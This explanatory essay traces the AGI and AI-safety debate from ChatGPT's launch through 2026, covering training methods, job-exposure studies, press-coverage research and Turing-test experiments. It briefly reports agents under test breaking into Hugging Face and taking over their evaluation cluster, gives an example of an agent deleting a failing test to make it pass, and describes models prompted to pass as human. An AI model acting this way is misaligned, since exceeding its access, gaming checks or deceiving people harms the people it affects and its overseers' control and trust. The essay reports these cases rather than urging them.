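# Is AI intelligent, and could general AI be made safe? The political debate since ChatGPT

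## From ChatGPT to an argument about general AI

The political debate over general AI is about whether companies can build machines that match people in most intellectual work, and whether anyone could make such machines safe. Researchers had argued about both questions for decades, mostly with each other. Many more people joined in after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language.

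OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview and asked users for feedback. Users could ask for help with code or a letter, and then ask follow-up questions. OpenAI warned from the start that some answers would sound plausible but be wrong. Most of the technology already existed. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI refined it with methods it had already used on a predecessor, InstructGPT. The launch post compares how the two models responded when asked to describe Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had come and was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506 and then described an imaginary visit.

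### Why a chat window mattered

Before ChatGPT, most people encountered AI inside other products, where it recommended videos or flagged harmful posts, and they didn't have to form a view of it. *The year ChatGPT changed almost everything*, a Bloomberg article published in The Star in late 2023, contrasts this with ChatGPT, where the AI was the product. People could use it without knowing how to program. NDTV's *ChatGPT के 4 साल पूरे* (2026), a fourth-anniversary article in Hindi, attributes its early popularity to this and reports more than a million users in the first five days and over 100 million a month by January 2023. Jauns.lv's *Šajā dienā mūsu dzīve mainījās*, a Latvian anniversary article, reports 1.2 billion weekly users for late 2026 and cites an OpenAI study of 1.5 million conversations in which about 70% of the queries were unrelated to work.

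The people arguing about AI were now largely people who had used it. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), told Bloomberg that audiences at business events in 2022 asked her what artificial intelligence was, and that a year later they worried about whether it would take over the world. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits The Star's list of newcomers to the debate: schools that banned the service and then let it back in, striking writers and actors, regulators holding hearings, and industry leaders who signed a statement on the risk of extinction.

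ChatGPT's use of language probably mattered as much as its price. People ordinarily judge whether somebody understands them by what that person says, and a chatbot produces sentences where a chess program produces only moves. Blake Lemoine, then a researcher at Google, had already concluded from LaMDA's written answers to his questions that the company's chatbot was sentient, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* recalled when ChatGPT was released. After the release, anyone with an OpenAI account could hold a similar conversation and draw their own conclusion.

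### How developers make a language model

The core of ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer, reason or act. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights bit by bit to improve the function's outputs.

The first stage is pre-training. Suppose the training text contains "The ship sailed into the harbour." The network receives the first five words and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). If it gives "harbour" the probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and moves on to more text. *International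 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes training on billions or trillions of examples, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Programmers don't write rules of grammar or facts of geography into the network, and it learns any of these only because doing so lowers the error.

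This stage produces a base model, which continues text. It makes an awkward assistant because it may follow a question with five more questions, as many web pages do. OpenAI used human judgements to turn its base model into ChatGPT. Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked several alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the sort of answer trainers had preferred. In the last step, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it does not change the network's design. The InstructGPT models differed from their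 predecessors only in the extra training on human data, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

The procedure rewards what trainers like, which is close to what is true or useful but not the same. OpenAI admitted this at launch. This training had no source of truth against which to check answers, and ChatGPT became wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

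A later kind of training replaces the human judge with an automatic check where possible. A developer gives the model a mathematical problem with a known answer, and the model writes, say, sixteen attempts. A program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the four attempts above the average more likely and the twelve below it less likely. For programming tasks, the check can be whether the code passes a set of tests.

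*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attributes its model's skill at reasoning to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, without large-scale human annotation. Nobody showed the model how to check its own work. It seems to have developed habits such as verifying a step or going back over an approach because attempts that contained them more often ended in the right answer. The written-out working is called a "chain of thought", and models that produce it at length are called reasoning models. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 such systems solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist.

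*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training on checkable tasks as an improvement on human feedback because it doesn't need people to judge the answers. That seems right for algebra, but it is less clear for a condolence letter or advice on a divorce, where no program can mark the answer and developers still use human feedback. Models may therefore improve fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

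### From the chatbot of 2022 to the agents of 2026

In 2022, ChatGPT took a message, wrote a reply and stopped. It had no access to the internet. Even DeepSeek's model of January 2025, despite its mathematical ability, could not use a search engine or a calculator while it worked.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer. It is built around the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but differs partly in its training and partly in the software around the model, which runs a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model writes an action as text, such as a command to open a file. The software carries out the command and feeds the result back as new text. The model then writes its next action, and the loop continues until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

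In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the agents ended up taking over the cluster of computers that ran their evaluation. The chatbot of 2022 could have written a paragraph about a break-in, but it had no means of attempting one. Jauns.lv describes a similar shift among ordinary users, who four years ago marvelled that they could talk to an AI at all and now have to decide which tasks and decisions to hand over to it.

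### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual tasks people can do, though the exact definition is disputed. A chess program would not count, however well it played, but a single system might if it could do a company's accounts, teach chemistry and learn an unfamiliar job from its manual.

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would, for example, do better research than the best biologists, out-argue the best lawyers and out-plan the best generals. No such system is known to exist, though in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported his remark and the calls for regulation that followed.

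Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. Researchers would call this behaviour misaligned because it satisfies the wording of the instruction but defeats its purpose.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a month would be catastrophic but not existential, because people would recover. An irreversible takeover by AI systems would be existential even if everyone survived. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies the present systems, is estimating an existential risk when he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

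### How AGI became a company goal

Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not invent it. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks, which is the earliest use he knows of. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the middle of the twentieth century. Goertzel's account deserves more trust because he was there and gives names and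 years, though he allows that someone may find an earlier use.

A small and rather embattled group of researchers took up the term AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Musser describes how they had persisted through the 1990s, a lean period for the field, when a person who talked of building thinking machines could be dismissed as a crank. Business leaders adopted the term later, and its meaning changed. According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged, the definition narrowed to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. OpenAI, DeepSeek and others now say AGI is their aim. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it suggested that AGI might have arrived or be close.

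### Intelligent, general, dangerous

The term "AGI" now comes up in debates about whether a system is intelligent, whether it is general, and whether it is dangerous, so people can disagree about AGI without noticing that they are answering different questions.

In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses two examples to show that level of ability and breadth of ability can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet users could ask them for almost anything. A score on a mathematics test is evidence about level of ability.

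Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is intelligent, and the answer depends on the kind of danger. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington state's public affairs broadcaster TVW, includes two different fears. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, fears that superintelligence built with present methods would go catastrophically wrong. That would require a machine that is very capable across a very wide range of tasks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. He worries about centralised control of AI, because he expects people to get most of their information through it. That could happen with systems no more intelligent than today's. One can also consistently believe that language models understand nothing and that an agent with access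 to a bank's computers is a hazard.

Public statements often combine claims about ability, breadth and danger. Wang, for example, warned of losing control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Doubting one of these claims does not answer the others.

### Dates

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had reached party politics. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported a split among technology companies over calls for a coordinated slowdown. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the American midterms as the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported the outcome.

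| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The Star |
| May 2023 | Industry leaders sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | The Star |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England | Bengio and colleagues |
| November 2023 | OpenAI dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstates him days later | The Star |
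| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes its reasoning model R1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| February 2025 | Governments meet for an AI summit in Paris | Bengio and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Agents under test at OpenAI break into Hugging Face | Christiano and Wiblin |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | Musser |
| September 2026 | Technology companies divide over a coordinated slowdown | ABC News |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of Congress in the US midterm elections | Chow |
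| November 2026 | Meta's head of AI writes that superintelligence is arriving | Common Dreams |

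## Whether the debate moved from jobs to safety

People often say that ChatGPT first made workers fear for their jobs, and that within about six months this fear gave way to fear of machines that nobody could control. Techdirt's *2023*, an opinion article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, calls 2023 the year of "AI panic" and blames two open letters for a flood of doomsday articles, whose claims politicians then took up. Some of the people she attacks agreed that the debate had shifted. Robert Wiblin, whose organisation 80,000 Hours gives career advice and takes extinction risk seriously, declared that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate".

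The claim that the debate began with jobs is less certain. Weiss-Blatt herself remembers the first articles as being about copyright in AI-generated images and students who cheated. Fears about jobs and control also existed before 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, review earlier research on press coverage and list both job displacement and loss of control among its long-standing worries. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, cite Fast and Horvitz, who found growing concern about losing control of AI in thirty years of *The New York Times*. Both fears were present at the start, so the question is how the balance between them changed.

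### What the job estimates measured

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of them at OpenAI, published *GPTs are GPTs* on 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The title plays on "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention, such as electricity, that changes work across the economy. They used O*NET, a database that describes American occupations as lists of tasks. Human annotators labelled the tasks, and GPT-4 labelled them again for comparison. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without making the result worse.

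The label E0 meant no exposure. E1 meant that a worker could get the saving from a language model alone. E2 meant that the saving would need further software on top of the model, such as a program that searches a company's files. If E1 and E2 also stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, the occupation has three possible scores:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

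A job with ten tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6. The three scores differ only in what they assume about extra software. That assumption also makes a large difference across the whole economy. Eloundou and colleagues put about 15% of American workers' tasks within reach of a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% within reach once companies had built software around it. Their most quoted result is that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

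None of this is a forecast of job losses. Eloundou and colleagues said their measure did not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. On their broadest measure, annotators rated mathematicians and tax preparers as fully exposed, meaning only that a model with the right software might halve the time each task takes. The annotators also knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations.

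Nine days later, Briggs and Kodnani (2023), economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, gave a larger number in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. In this estimate, four people who each have a quarter of their work exposed count as one full-time job, though all four may keep their jobs. For the United States, Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI would replace people only in occupations where it could do at least half the work, which came to about 7% of employment. They expected AI to assist another 63% and not to affect the remaining 30%.

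Firms with the same AI exposure score can end up needing less labour, the same amount or more, depending on demand, so the score doesn't measure displacement. Suppose a translation agency's staff spend 40% of their hours on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The agency can now do the same work in 80% of the hours. If orders stay the same, it needs a fifth less labour. If the lower cost brings in 25% more work, it needs as much labour as before, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If orders double, it has to hire.

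The score also does not indicate when any of this will happen. Anthis and colleagues discuss the "productivity paradox", the long delay economists have observed between the arrival of a general-purpose technology and large gains in output. Computers spread through offices in the 1970s and 1980s well before they raised productivity much. A company has to buy the software and reorganise its work, and some never do. The estimates of March 2023 therefore gave people good reason to think about their jobs, but hardly any information about who would lose one or when.

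### March to May 2023

The pause letter came between the two job estimates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated it 22 March 2023. The best-known claims about jobs and the best-known appeal about control appeared within ten days of each other. A chatbot's behaviour had caused a public scare even earlier. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February, and Weiss-Blatt treats the columnist Kevin Roose's account of a disturbing conversation with it as a turning point.

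The letter's signatories, among them Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They justified this in a single paragraph of questions that raised both jobs and loss of control. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop minds that might outnumber and replace us, and should we risk losing control of our civilisation? According to Weiss-Blatt, many signatories did not believe in an existential risk at all and wanted attention for whichever danger worried them. A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone feared extinction.

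On 1 May, *The New York Times* published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His resignation did more than any document to make fear of AI respectable, because he had helped invent the methods behind it. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. The interview covered more concerns than the headlines did. Hinton's immediate worry was that a flood of false photographs, videos and text would leave people unable to tell what was true. He also thought that AI might take away more than the drudgery in people's work, and further ahead he feared systems that behaved in ways nobody had intended.

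A US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May best illustrates how the two fears ran together. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Sam Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal told Altman, adding that jobs were his own biggest nightmare. Accounts of the exchange sometimes oversimplify it. Blumenthal offered jobs as a possible reading, though an odd one for a sentence about humanity's existence, and then asked Altman what his nightmare was.

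Altman did not at first correct the senator, who had taken a claim about survival to be about employment. He replied that he expected a significant impact on jobs, that GPT-4 was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that better jobs would follow. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman then said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

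Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it, as did the heads of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Of the main events of that spring, it was the only one that left out jobs. It also best fits the view that the debate had moved from jobs to safety, and it came at the end of the six months.

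### What the press counts show

Ryazanov and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English (eight American, five British and five Indian), covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The articles contain 49,120 sentences that mention AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they report a tenfold increase in their abstract.

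A program then labelled each sentence with "semantic frames", the kinds of situation its words call up. The verb "warn", for example, calls up the Warning frame. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the Warning frame became three times as common relative to all the others.

A danger frame does not show who or what is dangerous, so two annotators read a sample of 400 sentences containing one, half of them from before the launch. Some sentences presented AI as a remedy, such as a system that detects fraud. The share in which AI itself was the danger rose from 35% before the launch to 64% after it by one annotator's count, and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. These percentages apply only to sentences with a danger frame, not to everything written about AI.

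The annotators also sorted the sentences by type of danger. Each cell below gives their two separate counts, out of 200 sentences per period.

| Danger from AI | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| To humanity, including extinction | 23 and 21 | 33 and 35 |
| To the job market | 6 and 5 | 11 and 16 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 and 4 | 17 and 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 and 0 | 11 and 7 |
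| Broad or unspecified | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |
| All sentences with AI as the danger | 70 and 62 | 128 and 135 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to particular abuses, such as fraud, and to vague talk of "AI risks". Sentences about every kind of danger increased, including danger to jobs, but those about humanity's survival increased more slowly than the rest. Their share of the sentences that cast AI as the danger fell from about a third before the launch to about a quarter afterwards. The share about jobs held steady at just under 9% on one annotator's count and rose from 8% to 12% on the other's.

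That is close to the opposite of the common account, but the result is not firm. The job counts are so small that a handful of sentences could reverse the result, and the large unspecified group may include fears of either kind. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all the coverage that the statement provoked. It also excludes paywalled newspapers, including *The New York Times*.

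Ryazanov and colleagues found 15 articles that mentioned AGI before ChatGPT's launch and 100 after it, but these made up about 1.9% of AI articles in both periods because AI coverage as a whole grew about as fast. The growth in volume may have misled people at the time, since a daily news reader would have seen AGI mentioned far more often and could reasonably have concluded that the idea was taking over.

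*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify and classify the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3% reported social, economic or environmental harms, and 20.0% reported failures or dangers of AI systems themselves. An article could count in several categories. The first category covers much more than jobs, including inequality and pollution, and the second covers ordinary malfunctions as well as extinction. The paper also pools the whole period, so it cannot show a trend. But if safety had replaced economic worries in the news in 2023, economic and social harms would probably not be so far ahead in a sample that runs almost to the end of 2024.

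The dangers American readers encountered depended partly on which outlets they read. In outlets that a fact-checking website rates as right-wing, 25.7% of the articles reported social, economic or environmental harms, compared with 36.7% in left-wing outlets. Among reports of system failures, Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets tended to write about AI that might annihilate humankind, while left-wing outlets tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. A reader could easily have mistaken what one part of the press usually covered for a change in the whole debate.

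### Sweden, the Netherlands and a forum for worriers

Swedish opinion articles offer a rough check from another country and another kind of writing. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the country's leading newspapers for such articles published between 2000 and October 2023, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Of these, 31 argued about a short-term risk (a concrete, present problem), 11 argued about a long-term one (a hypothetical or existential threat), and 32 made no argument about risk. Articles about both kinds of risk became more frequent after ChatGPT's launch, but those about short-term risk increased much more. Because Bruinsma and colleagues count job displacement as a short-term risk, this too runs against the common account. However, jobs themselves were a minor theme, and only five articles were labelled "labour market".

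Academics wrote eight of the 11 Swedish articles on long-term risk, and a single mathematician wrote four of them, which shows how a few people can make a fear much more visible. Politicians and computer scientists wrote none, though computer scientists wrote 13 on short-term risk. The exact proportions are not very reliable, because there were only 74 articles and apparently one coder for each, but the gap between 31 and 11 is wide enough that some errors would not erase it.

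In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT had set off a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly hostile public alarm, in the Netherlands. They compared 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 with repeated surveys of a panel of adults over the same months. In a moral panic, both the coverage and the public mood should have become more negative, but neither did. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell slightly, and the panel came to expect a somewhat smaller and slightly better effect on society. People who saw more coverage learned of ChatGPT sooner, but the coverage did not detectably change their view of its effects.

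This is useful evidence against a general panic, but weaker evidence on whether the debate moved from jobs to safety. Dubèl and colleagues asked about ChatGPT, and a person may find a chatbot harmless but still fear the systems that come after it. They had no measurements from before ChatGPT's launch and did not ask separately about jobs and safety.

Members of the online forum LessWrong had argued for over a decade about how an advanced AI might destroy humanity. After ChatGPT appeared, the forum's discussion of AI risk moved towards tangible dangers, such as criminals using existing models to write malicious software. A text classifier put the share of posts about tangible dangers at under 30% in the year before the launch and almost 40% in the year after. The change looks smaller on measures that allow a post to be partly about tangible dangers and partly about superintelligence. Most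 members wrote about both, so the same people were discussing a wider range of dangers.

Anthis and colleagues help to explain why the two fears could grow together. They combined 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets with 57 interviews of people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. A computer model grouped the words of the texts into topics, and the interviewers asked people what they made of those topics. They were looking for what sociologists call frames, patterns of interpretation that make one aspect of a subject stand out. They identified three disputes: whether AI is designed from the top down or emerges from sheer scale, whether it is more like a tool or a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up.

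"Jobs or safety" is not one of the framework's three distinctions. Someone who thinks of AI as a humanlike colleague rather than a tool has reason to worry both about being replaced at work and about what the AI might want. Both worries can lead to the same demand to slow down. The framework maps positions but does not count how many people moved between them. The tweets also end on 20 April 2023, before Hinton's interview and the extinction statement.

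### Jobs come back

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The following month, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told employees he expected AI to shrink the company's office workforce. These claims were stronger than the estimates of March 2023, which had measured tasks and set no date. Both men also run companies that sell AI, and a warning that a product will replace half the junior staff also advertises it to employers.

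By then the predictions could be checked against employment data, and the early results were reassuring. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had spread quickly through Danish workplaces, but the study ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either pay or hours.

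*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracked monthly employment using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* among other measures. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022, even within the same firms. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall, so an average across all ages can hide such losses. The fall among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. One of the Swedish opinion articles had predicted something similar, that young people would struggle to find a first job once machines did the simpler tasks.

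In August 2026 the same economists published an update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and put the gap at 19%. This figure compares employment in the exposed group with employment in the comparison group, and is not the share of workers dismissed. If the comparison group stays at 100, a 19% gap means the exposed group has fallen to 81. But the gap is the same if the exposed group stays at 100 and the comparison group grows to about 123. Employers can also create this gap without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners.

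Remote work is a rival explanation for the decline. Most jobs that people can do from home are done at a computer, and those are also the jobs that language models can most easily do. Beginners learn from the people around them. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) found that software engineers received more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that junior engineers benefited most. An employer whose staff work from home may therefore decide that a beginner is no longer worth training, which would produce much the same figures. The timing gives this some support, because the decline began in late 2022, when few companies were making serious use of language models. Interest rates had also risen sharply that year, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

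Brynjolfsson and colleagues anticipated the objection and left out occupations that people can do from home in their 2025 paper. The gap among young workers remained. This is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation, but remote work could still be part of it, since few highly exposed occupations are left after that exclusion. AI has probably already made it harder for some young Americans to start a career, but it is much less certain how much of the 19% is due to AI.

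The return of concern about jobs matters to the political debate whatever its cause. If safety had replaced jobs as a concern in 2023, fear for jobs should have shrunk, at least as a share of what people wrote. No study of the period found that, although several could not have detected it, and the best count of newspaper sentences points slightly towards an increase. People wrote more about both fears. Concern about safety was added to concern about jobs, and the biggest change in the spring of 2023 was that a celebrated scientist and the heads of the AI companies themselves were now giving the safety warnings. Some of them came to warn about both. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of AI systems that escape human control and repeated his forecast about entry-level jobs.

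## Imitation, understanding and word prediction

Amodei's forecast about jobs and his warning about control both depend on language models doing something close to intellectual work. Many critics deny that they do. They argue that a model produces text that looks like the result of thinking, and that readers assume there is a mind behind it because they have only ever seen such text from other people. This dispute over what fluent behaviour is evidence of began long before machines could produce it.

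### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and she tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the version most researchers now use, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

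The players communicate by typing, which hides their bodies, so the game tests only intellectual capacities. The questions can cover almost any field. Turing's own examples were writing a sonnet, adding two numbers and solving a chess problem. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason. Losing therefore proves little, and his argument concerns a machine that wins.

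Turing's best argument is about how people judge each other. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can feel another person's thoughts either, and that we assume by polite convention that other people think. Examiners who suspect that a student has learnt something "parrot fashion" ask follow-up questions, and Turing imagined doing the same with a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", and the machine answers that it would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. If the answers stayed that good, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance.

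Turing set no pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games, points out that the often-quoted figure of 70% comes from a separate prediction. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with a simpler test in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reported that their best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% and 67%.

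*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a harder test, in which the machine competed against a person. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), gives the fullest account. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine in a split window, and had to choose the human after at most five minutes. The players were 126 students and 158 paid online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the person. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%.

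Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. In some games they added a "persona prompt", which told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple handwritten rules.

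| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

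Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators weren't merely guessing, which would also produce a score of 50%. They identified ELIZA as a machine about three times in four, so they were paying attention. The 15-minute games partly answer the complaint that five minutes is too short. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has also passed in Finnish, in a test where most participants used language models at least monthly.

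Turing predicted that interrogators would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time. They identified even the plain version of GPT-4.5 only 64% of the time, which meets that standard. But the standard is low, since ELIZA fooled the online workers in 27% of games, just short of the 30% needed to meet it.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means it was not strictly indistinguishable from a person, because somebody who reversed every verdict on it would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines talk, and GPT-4.5 fitted the idea of a human better than the humans did. They add that people told to play an introverted 19-year-old might have done equally well.

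Whether the test measures intelligence depends on what the interrogators asked. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited linguistic style to justify their verdicts. Not knowing something was among the more reliable signs of a human. Turing foresaw this when he wrote that a machine playing the game would deliberately get its sums wrong. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

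Jones and Bergen deny that the models won by superficial tricks, because to win a game a model must seem more human than a real person. This argument is weak because, if interrogators judge by style, a model told to write slang can beat a person who punctuates carefully. The persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The safe conclusion is that the prompted models of 2025 could pass for a human stranger in a short typed chat with a layperson who had nothing at stake. That matters for fraud, but the experiments were not designed to recruit AI experts, pay for correct answers or run for hours.

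*RogueAI* (2026), which presents a game about spotting deceptive chatbots, notes that few researchers think passing the Turing test in a casual setting is evidence of intelligence. Fluent text is no longer scarce. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Most of the interrogators were friendly. Turing's examination on the sonnet was a probe, and the objections below are meant to hold even if a machine passes it.

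### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection in 1980. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules and passes out symbols which, unknown to him, are correct answers. The argument has three premises:

1. The man runs a program that passes the Turing test in Chinese.
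2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.

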